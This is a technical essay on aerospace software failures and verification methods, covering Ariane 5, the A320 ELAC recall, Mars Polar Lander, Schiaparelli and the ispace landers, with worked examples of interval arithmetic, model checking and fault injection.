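Every check takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the SRI computer. The engineers therefore looked for operations that could raise an exception, and found seven variables whose conversion might do so. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they believed these were either physically limited or far below the limit. This assumption about BH was correct for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

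The analysis had found the dangerous conversion but lacked the right range of values, and the board saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The source code did not explain why they were left unprotected. The partners had agreed on the decision at several contractual levels, but an outside reviewer would have had to search a very large set of documents to find the reason.

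### Tests that left out the trajectory or the unit

The partners had also agreed not to put the Ariane 5 trajectory into the SRI's requirements, so the supplier could build a unit that met its specification and still failed on a normal flight. The specification did not list the limits of the chosen design either. If it had stated the highest horizontal velocity that the alignment function could handle, someone could have compared that value with the planned trajectory.

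The supplier rigorously tested the SRI against environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 required, but never tested it against the rocket's countdown and flight sequence. A bench test cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can rotate the unit on a turntable to stimulate its gyroscopes and feed in simulated accelerometer signals. Lions concluded that this test would have exposed the failure.

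The second opportunity came at a simulation facility, where the project ran many closed-loop tests of complete flights, including flights with abnormal trajectories and broken equipment. Much of the real equipment took part, but software models replaced the two SRIs. The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project dropped this for four reasons:

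- The SRI should already be fully qualified by its own tests.
- The electronics that produced the artificial signals were not precise enough to test navigation.
- Engineers could simulate SRI failures only with a model.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made the connection more complex and possibly less precise.

The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision risky. Engineers could have shown the precision of the guidance by separate calculation, while the system test should have shown that the real parts worked together. The first reason, that equipment tests had already covered the unit, was also weaker than it looked, because those tests had left out the trajectory. The models presumably supplied correct flight data whatever the trajectory, so the simulated rocket kept flying where the real one would have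 lost its guidance.

### Finding the overflow without running the program

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One of its basic methods is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could have. The rules for addition and subtraction are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

Multiplying an interval by a positive number multiplies both ends. A conversion to a 16-bit integer is safe if the whole interval lies between −32,768 and 32,767.

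The inquiry report contains no values of BH, so the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the factor of five between the two rockets. Suppose that

$$\mathrm{BH} = 110\,v + e,$$

where $v$ is the horizontal velocity in metres per second and $e$ is an error between −200 and 200. If Ariane 4 accelerates horizontally by at most 2 m/s², it reaches at most 80 m/s in the 40 seconds before the alignment function stops. An analyser given that range calculates

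$$110\times[0,80]+[-200,200]=[-200,\;9000]$$

and reports that the conversion is safe. There even seems to be a large margin, since BH could more than triple without overflowing.

At five times the acceleration, Ariane 5 reaches up to 400 m/s in the same time, which gives

$$110\times[0,400]+[-200,200]=[-200,\;44200].$$

The upper end is above 32,767, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. With these numbers, a rocket at full acceleration would reach the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

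Both calculations use the same program, and both results are correct for the range supplied. With the Ariane 4 range, the analyser would have correctly proved that no overflow could occur on Ariane 4, but the proof would not have applied to Ariane 5. With no range, it would have had to allow any velocity the variable could hold, and would have reported an overflow for both rockets. An engineer could then have added protection or entered a range to remove the warning.

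An analyser therefore could not have replaced the missing trajectory data. But the assumed range would have been in a file, where someone on the new project could have compared it with the new trajectory. The board similarly recommended that the project identify the assumptions all flight software made about its inputs and verify the range of every variable.

Interval arithmetic can also raise false alarms because it doesn't track how values are related. If $x$ lies between 0 and 10, then $x-x$ is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives $[-10,10]$. Loops are also difficult to analyse. If a program calculates velocity by adding a little to the previous value every millisecond, the upper bound grows forever unless the analyser can determine that the loop stops after 40 seconds.

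Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, avoids many of these false alarms. It also tracks relations between variables, such as a limit on their difference, and has special methods for the filters that smooth sensor readings. In November 2003 it analysed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no alarms. The developers then extended it to the flight control software of the Airbus A380.

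This is a stronger result than a long run of passed tests, because Astrée considers every input in the stated ranges and is designed to catch every error of the kinds it covers, though it can also raise false alarms. It covers run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero and reads past the end of an array. A program with none of these errors can still lower an aircraft's nose when it should raise it.

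### Why the identical backup failed too

Ariane 5's fault logic treated a failed SRI as broken hardware. If a component fails at random, another of the same design will probably still work, so it makes sense to shut down the first and switch to the second. Lions traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures and considering software correct until someone showed a fault.

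Let $q$ be the chance that random damage disables one unit during a flight, and $c$ the chance that the flight triggers a fault in the design that both units share. If both are small,

$$P(\text{both units fail}) \approx q^2+c.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, random damage disables both units once in a million flights. Adding a third identical unit reduces this to once in a billion but does not change $c$. On Ariane 5, any normal flight would have made BH too large, so the shared fault was certain to appear and adding more identical units could not have helped.

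Le Lann adds that the number of units needed depends on how they fail. If a failed unit goes silent, the system needs $f+1$ units to survive $f$ failures. If a failed unit can send wrong values, the main computer needs a majority of working units, so the system needs $2f+1$. Ariane 5 had two units, which was enough to survive one failure only if the failed unit went silent. The active SRI instead sent diagnostic data that looked like flight data. Le Lann calls this a separate fault that might have destroyed a later rocket, but acknowledges that a third SRI would not have saved Flight 501.

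The rocket could have survived if the SRI had responded to the exception by stopping only the alignment function, because the calculations needed for flight would have continued. The board recommended confining exceptions in this way where possible and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepted all the recommendations. Its planned corrections included switching off alignment after lift-off, ending the processor shutdown and testing the SRI electronics with real trajectories.

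### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Identical programs share every fault, so one possible remedy is to have a different team write the backup. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea, the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether an imaginary defence system should launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

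Knight and Leveson then compared the programs' answers to a million random inputs with those of a reference program. The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own measured rate, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

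The programmers were students and the task was small, so the factor of ten may not apply to flight software. Separate versions can still help, since most failures were not shared.

Two separately written SRI programs might have prevented the failure, because one team might have stored BH in 32 bits or protected the conversion. But both teams would have worked from a specification that left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and if both had assumed Ariane 4 velocities, they could both have chosen 16 bits.

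### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose text appears on an independent site, NTSB Reports (2025). According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators, the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

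The suspected cause was in one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the elevator and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines the same day, identified only ELAC B hardware running software version L104 as vulnerable. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not vulnerable. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

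Radiation can corrupt data by flipping a bit in memory. Suppose a computer stores an elevator command of 0.05 degrees as the integer 5, in hundredths of a degree. If the bit worth 16,384 flips, the command becomes 163.89 degrees, and a simple range check will reject it. If the bit worth 256 flips instead, the command becomes 2.61 degrees, which could be a normal value. To catch that error, the program needs another safeguard, such as a second copy of the number or a comparison with the previous command. Ordinary static analysis doesn't warn of these errors because it assumes that memory still holds what the program last wrote there.

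An identical backup makes sense for a random event like this flip, since radiation is unlikely to corrupt the same number in both computers at once. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue identified only the second ELAC as faulty. But a backup also has to take over smoothly, and according to the French notice, the pitch-down happened during what was probably a switchover between ELACs.

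Although keeping old software was the source of danger on Ariane 5, Airbus fixed the A320 by restoring an earlier version. It told airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this mandatory. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours of work each. Some older aircraft needed a replacement computer because airlines could not change the software on the installed one.

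The cause remains uncertain. Airbus did not explain in its alert which change in L104 had created the vulnerability. The NTSB text mentions a concern with the design of the ELAC software, but only as a possible contributing factor in an open investigation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still calls the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but allows newer approved versions as well as L103+. The recall did not have to wait for a proven cause because an aircraft could have been lost and the older software was ready to install.

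### Software error or system error?

The Ariane board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the SRI's software. Le Lann objected that the programmers had made no design error, because they had correctly built what the specification described. In his view, the faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning a mission's needs into a complete specification for each part.

Le Lann identifies three kinds of fault. When collecting the requirements, the engineers did not list horizontal velocity as an external quantity on which the software depended, or state that alignment should end at lift-off. In the design, they relied on identical units without proving that the units had no shared fault. When sizing the system, they gave BH 16 bits without finding out how large it could become on Ariane 5. A rocket's horizontal velocity is a question of physics, and Le Lann argues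 that programmers should not be expected to guess it.

He supports this with a thought experiment. If a hardware circuit had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the rocket would have crashed in the same way, and the board would have blamed a hardware error.

He writes that the SRI sent BH to the main computer, where it helped determine the nozzle commands, but the inquiry board's report describes BH as an internal value of the alignment function. The conflict does not affect his main point, since BH depended on the rocket's velocity in either case.

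The two readings are also closer than Le Lann suggests. The board itself criticised the missing trajectory data and the incomplete system tests, and recommended clearer cooperation between the partners. ESA admitted shortcomings in the "system approach concerning the software", but added that the report did not implicate the system architecture. The disagreement over architecture matters in practice because an agency that blames a software error will mainly review code, and could leave in place a design in which two identical units fail together.

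Le Lann overstates his case when he claims that the rocket would have failed even if engineers had proved every part correct against its specification. The claim is true if the proof only had to show that the alignment function gave correct results before launch. But a proof that the conversion could never overflow would have required a limit on horizontal velocity, and the specification gave none, so someone would have had to ask for it. The answer could still have been the Ariane 4 value, which is why Le Lann wants the customer to restate the range of every external quantity for each new mission.

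## Landing logic in Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli

Landing logic is the set of rules that software uses to decide when to release a Mars lander's parachute, fire its engines and shut them off. These decisions are irreversible, and nobody on Earth can help with them because radio signals take minutes to arrive. The rules rely on sensor readings, some of which are wrong. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably shut off its engines 40 metres above the ground. In 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli shut off its engines at an altitude of 3.7 kilometres.

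### How a false signal could stop the engines

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. Twelve minutes before the expected landing, it turned to enter the atmosphere. Its antenna then pointed away from Earth and contact ended as planned, but controllers never received another signal.

The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground while it still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled when the foot touched down. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because further thrust could tip the lander over. A signal from any one leg was therefore enough to stop them.

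The most detailed account of the logic is in the JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of the board that investigated the failure. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. For one leg, in simplified form, it worked like this:

```
at the start:
    last := false;  current := false;  touched := false
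    healthy := true;  enabled := false

every 10 milliseconds:
    last := current
    current := sensor reading
    if last and current then
        touched := true
    if touched and healthy and enabled then
        stop the engines

once, when the radar measures 40 metres:
    if last and current then
        healthy := false
    enabled := true
```

Once `touched` is true, nothing in the program makes it false again. The legs snapped open hard enough to disturb the sensors, and a disturbance lasting two readings would have had this effect:

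| Moment | `last` | `current` | `touched` | `enabled` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs still folded | false | false | false | false | none |
| Legs open, first false reading | false | true | false | false | none |
| 10 milliseconds later, second false reading | true | true | true | false | the program records a touchdown at 1,500 m |
| Legs at rest | false | false | true | false | the record remains |
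| Lander passes 40 m | false | false | true | true | the sensor passes the health check |
| Next reading | false | false | true | true | the engines stop |

The legs opened about 63 seconds before the lander reached the 40-metre mark. By then the sensor was working correctly and indicated no contact, so it passed the health check. Engineers had designed that check to exclude a sensor stuck in the "contact" position, and it could not detect one that had given a false signal earlier and recovered.

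John Casani, who chaired the board, gave the speeds to Congress. According to Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped. Mars's gravity is about 3.7 m/s², so over the remaining 40 metres it would have accelerated to

$$v=\sqrt{13^2+2\times 3.7\times 40}\approx 22\ \text{m/s}.$$

The planned landing speed was 2.4 m/s.

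Engineers corrected the program for the next lander, due in 2001, with one line. The line sets `touched` to false at every reading, just before the program compares `last` and `current`, so it no longer keeps an old signal.

### How strong the evidence is

Whether a false signal counted as a touchdown depended on how long it lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can cover at most one reading, and a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two. If a signal lasts $T$ milliseconds, with $T$ between 10 and 20, and can begin at any point between readings, the chance that it covers two is

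$$p=\frac{T-10}{10}.$$

In tests with a development model and with the flight legs, the average signal lasted from 5 to 33 milliseconds. Those legs might no longer have behaved like new ones, so engineers also opened the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The first test gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds, and the second gave 16, 12 and 25. By the formula, a 12-millisecond signal had a 20% chance of registering as a touchdown, a 16-millisecond signal had a 60% chance, and the longest signal in each test was certain to register. One registered signal was enough to stop the engines. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) reports a larger set of tests on the 2001 lander, in which opening the legs tripped a sensor four times out of five.

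The tests show what the program would have done if the lander got that far, but not whether it did, because Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent. Casani called the evidence for an early shutdown compelling, but his board considered six other causes plausible, including a loss of control, a landing site too rough to survive, and a parachute that came down on top of the lander. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a separate review for NASA, concluded that if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, they almost certainly stopped too early. It called the decision to fly without descent data a major mistake, partly because later missions could learn nothing from the parts of the landing that had worked.

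### The requirement that never reached the programmers

The project required the software not to use the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height later changed to 40 metres. Engineers intended this requirement to protect against faulty sensors and brief false signals, and it should have prevented the error.

They wrote this sentence into the system requirements, which covered the whole lander. They then copied the rest of the passage into the more detailed software requirements, including the 100 readings a second, the two consecutive readings and the exclusion of failed sensors, but left out the sentence about 12 metres. The programmers worked from the software requirements, and the testers checked the program against the same document, so neither group had a reason to notice the omission.

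Another requirement made the omission dangerous. Earlier missions had run into trouble when the processor load suddenly changed, so the project asked for the software to start reading the touchdown sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the program was already reading the sensors when the legs opened, and without the 12-metre sentence nobody told the programmers to ignore those readings. If the program had started reading the sensors at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

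The original sentence would also have been stronger if it had explained its purpose. It said only that the data must not be used before 12 metres, so a programmer could have believed that the `enabled` variable was enough, since the engines kept running until that variable became true. If the sentence had added that the legs produce false signals of up to 33 milliseconds when they open, the programmer would probably have asked what happens to such a signal.

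### Tests that came close

The false signals were known from a component test on 16 June 1997, when engineers opened a landing leg and recorded them. Two weeks later, another group met to review the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there, and nobody discussed the signals.

The best chance to catch the flaw came on 4 June 1998, when technicians opened the legs of the assembled lander with the real touchdown code running. The program detected nothing, even when the technicians pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing. They found that the sensors were not properly connected because of an error in the wiring drawing. After they rewired the legs and pushed on the feet again, the program detected a touchdown. This showed that the wiring worked, but nobody opened the legs again to find out how the whole system behaved when the legs moved, which had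 been the purpose of the original test.

The project tested the logic with a faulty touchdown sensor that signalled contact constantly. The health check excluded that sensor, and the sensors on the other legs triggered engine shutdown at the right moment. This gave the engineers some confidence in the logic, but the test covered only a permanent fault, which the health check can catch because the false signal is still present at 40 metres.

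Engineers finally found the error by accident during a test with the 2001 lander. A test engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed his mistake and let go. He was surprised when the engines later shut down before the simulated landing. By pressing and releasing the button, he had given the program the brief false signal that no planned test included.

### The missing rule in temporal logic

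The program broke the rule that the engines may stop only below 40 metres, and only if the sensor signalled contact at both of the last two readings. A rule like this can be written precisely enough for a computer to check.

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules about the order of events. It takes the usual "and" ($\wedge$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) and adds operators for time. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\mathbf{Y}$ means "at the previous step". For one leg the rule becomes

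$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\textit{stop}\;\rightarrow\;\textit{low}\,\wedge\,\textit{contact}\,\wedge\,\mathbf{Y}\,\textit{contact}\bigr),$$

where *stop* means that the program stops the engines at this step, *low* that the lander has passed 40 metres, and *contact* that the sensor gives a positive reading. In the last row of the trace, *stop* and *low* are true but *contact* is false, so the program breaks the rule.

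This rule alone would accept a program that never stops the engines. A second one has to demand that they stop in time. $\mathbf{F}_{\le 5}$ means "within five steps", which at 10 milliseconds a step is the permitted 50 milliseconds:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\textit{ground}\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{F}_{\le 5}\,\textit{off}\bigr).$$

Here *ground* means that the lander is really standing on Mars, and *off* that the engines are off.

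### How a model checker would find the error

A model checker is a program that tests a rule against everything another program can do. It works from a model, which is a simplified description of the program and its surroundings. For the touchdown logic, each state of the model consists of the variables' current values and the phase of the landing. Each of the three legs has four true-or-false variables (`last`, `current`, `touched` and `healthy`), and the legs share a fifth, `enabled`. These 13 variables have $2^{13}=8{,}192$ possible combinations. With five phases, from folded legs to standing on the ground, there are at most 40,960 states.

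The checker begins with the starting state and works out every state that could come next, with each sensor reading either true or false and the landing either staying in its phase or moving to the next. It does the same for each state it hasn't already visited, until there are none left. If a step breaks the rule, the checker goes back through the states that led to it and prints them as a counterexample.

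The checker can search exhaustively because it skips states it has already visited. In the 63 seconds between the opening of the legs and the 40-metre mark, the program read each sensor about 6,300 times, so a single sensor could have produced $2^{6300}$ sequences of readings. No set of tests could cover them all. But the program stores only a few true-or-false values, so nearly all of these sequences lead to states that the checker has already examined.

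For the original Mars Polar Lander code and the first rule, the shortest counterexample is:

1. The sensor gives a positive reading above 40 metres.
2. It gives a second one, and `touched` becomes true.
3. It gives a negative reading.
4. The lander passes 40 metres, and the sensor passes the health check.
5. The program takes another reading and stops the engines.

Step 3 is necessary because without it the health check would exclude the sensor. A tester might not think of a signal that comes and goes at the right times, but a model checker covers that case along with all the others. Engineers don't have to specify that opening the legs disturbs the sensors, because the model allows any reading at any moment unless they restrict it.

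The corrected program passes the first rule but would fail a stricter version of it. Taken literally, the dropped requirement excludes every reading from above 40 metres, so both positive readings have to come from below that height. Suppose a false signal begins at the last reading before the lander passes 40 metres. Only `current` is true at the health check, so the sensor passes, and one more positive reading stops the engines. For this to happen, the false signal would have to begin within a particular hundredth of a second, long after the legs had come to rest. Once the checker has found this case, engineers could reasonably accept the risk or remove it by clearing both readings at 40 metres.

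Checking the second rule reveals a different weakness. If all three sensors are stuck in the "contact" position at 40 metres, the health check excludes all of them, and the engines never receive the command to stop. Accepting a stuck sensor would defeat the purpose of the first rule, so no change to the health check solves both problems. The lander would need other evidence of touchdown.

Model checking would have helped Mars Polar Lander only if somebody had written the first rule. That rule came from the sentence that the software requirements left out, so a model checker given only those requirements might have checked everything else and found no fault. Even a correct rule about sensor readings does not guarantee that the lander is on the ground. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds at a height of 30 metres satisfies the first formula and still destroys the lander. Requiring signals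 from two legs would protect against this, but the engines would keep running until the second leg touched down, and the lander might tip over.

The method also suits this program unusually well because nearly all its variables are either true or false. An altitude or an angle has so many possible values that the number of states soon becomes too large to check. Engineers then have to group the values, as this model does with "above 40 metres" and "below 40 metres", and they can miss an error inside a group.

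### One second of wrong data on Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli's failure involved such an angle. ESA built the 577-kilogram module to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission, and it reached the planet on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted data throughout its descent, so investigators could trace what its software did. The main account is *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the report by an inquiry board that ESA's inspector general chaired.

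| Seconds after the parachute command | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1 | The parachute is fully open and the module swings; a rotation sensor reaches its maximum |
| 40 | The front heat shield falls away |
| 56 | The radar switches on |
| 83 | The software begins to use the radar despite a failed consistency check |
| 86 | The parachute and rear shell separate |
| 88 | The thrusters start |
| 91 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
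| 125 | The module hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* puts the planned burn at 30 seconds. Schiaparelli's thrusters ran for three.

The module calculated its orientation from gyroscopes in its inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measured how fast it was turning. If the turning rate is $\omega$, the change in angle over a period of time is

$$\Delta\theta=\int \omega\,dt.$$

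A module that turns at 10 degrees per second for half a second has turned by 5 degrees. The software adds each new change to the angle it already has, so errors remain in the total.

When the parachute opened, the module swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, faster than the IMU could measure. The IMU then reported that it was saturated, meaning that the true rate was at or above the maximum it could measure. During this warning, the software calculated the module's angle as if it were turning at exactly the maximum rate in one direction, although it kept reversing direction. The warning lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted in Lakdawalla (2016). By the end of it, the calculated angle was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the module nearly upside down when it was hanging almost upright under its parachute.

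### How a distance became a negative altitude

The error did no harm until the radar switched on. The radar measured the slant range, the distance to the ground along the module's own axis. If the module is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, this distance is longer than the altitude, and the software corrects for it:

$$h=R\cos\theta.$$

At a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres and with the module almost upright, the slant range $R$ was also about 3.7 kilometres. With the wrong angle, the software calculated

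$$h=3.7\ \text{km}\times\cos 165^\circ=3.7\ \text{km}\times(-0.966)\approx-3.6\ \text{km}.$$

The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so the result was an altitude far below the surface. (BBC News' *Schiaparelli* gives it as several metres below, but that doesn't fit the angle or the inquiry's description of the figure as "negative and very big".)

The software released the parachute once the altitude was below a certain limit, and −3.6 kilometres is below any limit. It decided when to stop the thrusters by calculating the module's energy from its height and speed. In the usual form, the energy per kilogram is $gh+v^2/2$. With the wrong altitude, the first part was

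$$3.7\times(-3{,}570)\approx-13{,}200\ \text{J/kg}.$$

Even at 150 m/s, the speed at which the module later hit the ground, the second part is only 11,250 J/kg. The sum was therefore negative. The software treated this as a sign that the landing was nearly complete and stopped the thrusters as soon as their control logic allowed.

The inquiry also found a sign error in the code for saturated readings, which could make the software add up the rotation in the wrong direction. The error did not affect the outcome, because the cosine of −165 degrees equals the cosine of 165 degrees, so the software would have computed the same negative altitude either way.

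### What the inquiry blamed

Engineers had believed that the saturation warning would last 15 milliseconds. If the error grew evenly to 165 degrees over one second, the effect of a shorter warning is easy to estimate:

| Length of the warning | Error in the angle | Altitude calculated at 3.7 km |
|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 2.5° | 3.7 km |
| 200 milliseconds | 33° | 3.1 km |
| 500 milliseconds | 82.5° | 0.5 km |
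| 1 second | 165° | −3.6 km |

The inquiry agreed that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the warning had lasted only 15 milliseconds. It called the long warning the fundamental cause and traced it to how the project accepted the IMU from its supplier. Nobody recorded the length of the warning when the unit was delivered or tested the unit's behaviour at saturation afterwards. The main contractor wrote the mathematical model of the IMU used in simulations, although the supplier knew the unit better.

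Closed-loop tests did not reveal the mistake because they did not use the real IMU. The test bench contained one, but engineers used it only to check the electrical connections and the signs of its signals. The software received its data from a model that contained the engineers' own assumption, much as a model replaced the missing guidance units in Ariane 5's system tests.

The board also blamed the modelling of the parachute. Before the flight, engineers had run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a landing many times with randomly varied wind, weight and other conditions. Their model left out the way a parachute rapidly widens and narrows when it opens at twice the speed of sound. In many landings simulated with NASA's more detailed model, the swinging exceeded the IMU's limit. ESA's own simulations had also included a case with a turning rate above 150 degrees per second, but the project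 did not examine what would happen in similar cases. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the board concluded that the test would not have helped because it would have taken place below the speed of sound.

A third cause was the fault logic, which allowed for a faulty radar but not a wrong angle. The designers had reasoned, correctly, that the module could not land without radar, so they programmed the software to use the radar after a few seconds even if it still disagreed with the IMU. The two disagreed for more than five seconds, and the software then combined a correct distance with a wrong angle without checking the angle.

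Schiaparelli's radar data contradicted the estimated angle. The radar was receiving good echoes from the ground, but if the module had been nearly upside down, the radar would have pointed at the sky and received none. The inquiry board recommended plausibility checks to catch impossible results, such as a negative altitude, a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second, or a downward acceleration greater than gravity.

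A plausibility check also needs a safe response. If the software had replaced every negative altitude with zero, the altitude would still have been low enough to release the parachute. The board thought that Schiaparelli could have used its radar to work out its tilt again and perhaps land safely, but the project would have had to design and test that backup mode in advance. The project left it out partly because many of Schiaparelli's components had no spare, so a single failure could end the mission anyway. The board did not accept this as a reason to give the software no way of recovering from bad data.

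### Two lunar landings by ispace

On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander because its software made the opposite decision and rejected a correct altitude reading (ispace, 2023). As the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped away by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude suddenly rose. A filter compared this reading with the altitude that the software expected, treated the difference as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's readings from then on. The software could no longer correct its altitude estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second. It would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground at that speed, but it ran out of fuel and fell. The company had moved the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations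 did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. Like Schiaparelli's fault logic, the filter was designed on the assumption that a disagreement meant a bad altimeter and that the software's own estimate was right.

The company's second lander crashed on 6 June 2025, again after trouble with its altitude readings. This time ispace (2025) blamed the hardware and found no fault with the landing software. The laser range finder delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, probably because it performed worse than expected or had deteriorated in flight. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), the corrections made after the first crash worked, but the company still did not know exactly what had gone wrong in the range finder. The company, which built the lander, reached its finding internally and planned an outside review and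 more sensor tests.

### Injecting faults into the landing logic

Engineers can use fault injection to look for such errors before a flight. They run the real landing software in a closed-loop simulation and change the signals between the simulated sensors and the program. They know the simulated lander's true position, so they can see when the software does something wrong.

The first step is to list every signal that affects an irreversible action. For each signal the testers then list the ways in which it can go wrong. The losses described above suggest at least these:

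| Fault | What to inject | Case |
|---|---|---|
| False, then normal again | contact signals of 5, 15 and 25 milliseconds as the legs open | Mars Polar Lander |
| Saturated | the maximum turning rate for 15 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds and 1 second as the parachute opens | Schiaparelli |
| Late | a first altitude reading at 3 km, 1 km and 500 m | ispace, 2025 |
| Missing | no radio commands after touchdown | Mars Polar Lander's backup receiver |
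| Correct but surprising | a sudden 3 km rise in altitude at a crater rim | ispace, 2023 |

The durations of injected faults should lie on both sides of any time limit in the program. Mars Polar Lander's software needed two readings 10 milliseconds apart, so a test with only a 5-millisecond signal would have passed. Testers should also go beyond the values in the specification. A tester who believed that Schiaparelli's warning lasted 15 milliseconds could have injected a 15-millisecond warning and recorded a safe landing. It is more useful to lengthen the fault until the landing fails, then ask the supplier whether the real sensor could behave that way.

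For late signals, the corresponding result is the lowest altitude at which the first reading still leaves enough room to brake. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact with the 2025 lander ended at 193 metres, when it was moving at 42 metres per second. If all of that speed was downwards, stopping within the remaining height required a deceleration of

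$$\frac{v^2}{2h}=\frac{42^2}{2\times193}\approx4.6\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

and the engines also had to cancel the Moon's gravity of 1.6 m/s². Testers can compare the total, 6.2 m/s², with what the engines can deliver at that point, and set a deadline for the first reading.

The second step is to inject every fault in every phase of the landing and at the boundaries between phases, where the logic changes. Each run has to continue until the lander is down. On Mars Polar Lander, a test that ended when the legs were open would have missed the problem, because the false signal had no effect until a minute later. The testers should judge success by the simulated lander's true height when the engines stop, not by whether the program detected a touchdown, because the program's detection can be wrong.

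This produces many runs, but a feasible number. A landing with six phases, four sensors and four kinds of fault per sensor has 96 single faults. If one landing takes six minutes to simulate, testing them all takes less than ten hours on one simulator. The 4,560 possible pairs of these faults would take 19 days. Varying the length and starting time of each fault multiplies both figures. Engineers can use a model checker to narrow the choice, since each counterexample it finds is also a test case.

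Testers can invalidate a test for a missing signal by sending that signal during setup. Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived for 24 hours. After landing, however, the software skipped this timer unless it had received a command since touchdown. If the main receiver had failed during descent, the timer would therefore never have triggered the switch, although a separate timed sequence would in most cases have done so a few days later. The JPL Special Review Board found that the project had tested the loss of commands after landing, but that in each test the engineers had first sent commands to the landed craft to set up the fault. Those commands were enough for the software to start the timer.

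The board recommended that engineers repeat a test after correcting a flaw in it, and whenever the software or hardware involved changes. A new landing site is also a reason to repeat tests. For ispace's first lander, a new route over a crater rim made the old simulations incomplete, even without any change to the filter or altimeter.

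## Independent assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX and Starliner

In several of the failures so far, the testers shared a wrong assumption with the programmers. An outside reviewer may not share it, but can help only if the developer provides the right information and nobody can simply overrule the findings. Reviews of two Boeing vehicles had problems with both conditions. Flight control software on the 737 MAX airliner contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, after the regulator had left much of its review to Boeing's own employees. The Starliner astronaut capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first uncrewed flight in December 2019 because of a timer error that neither Boeing nor NASA had caught.

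### Three kinds of independence

The usual standard for this work is IEEE 1012, from an international association of engineers. In its 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- technical: the reviewers did not help to develop the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible
- managerial: they decide what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission
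- financial: the developer does not control their budget

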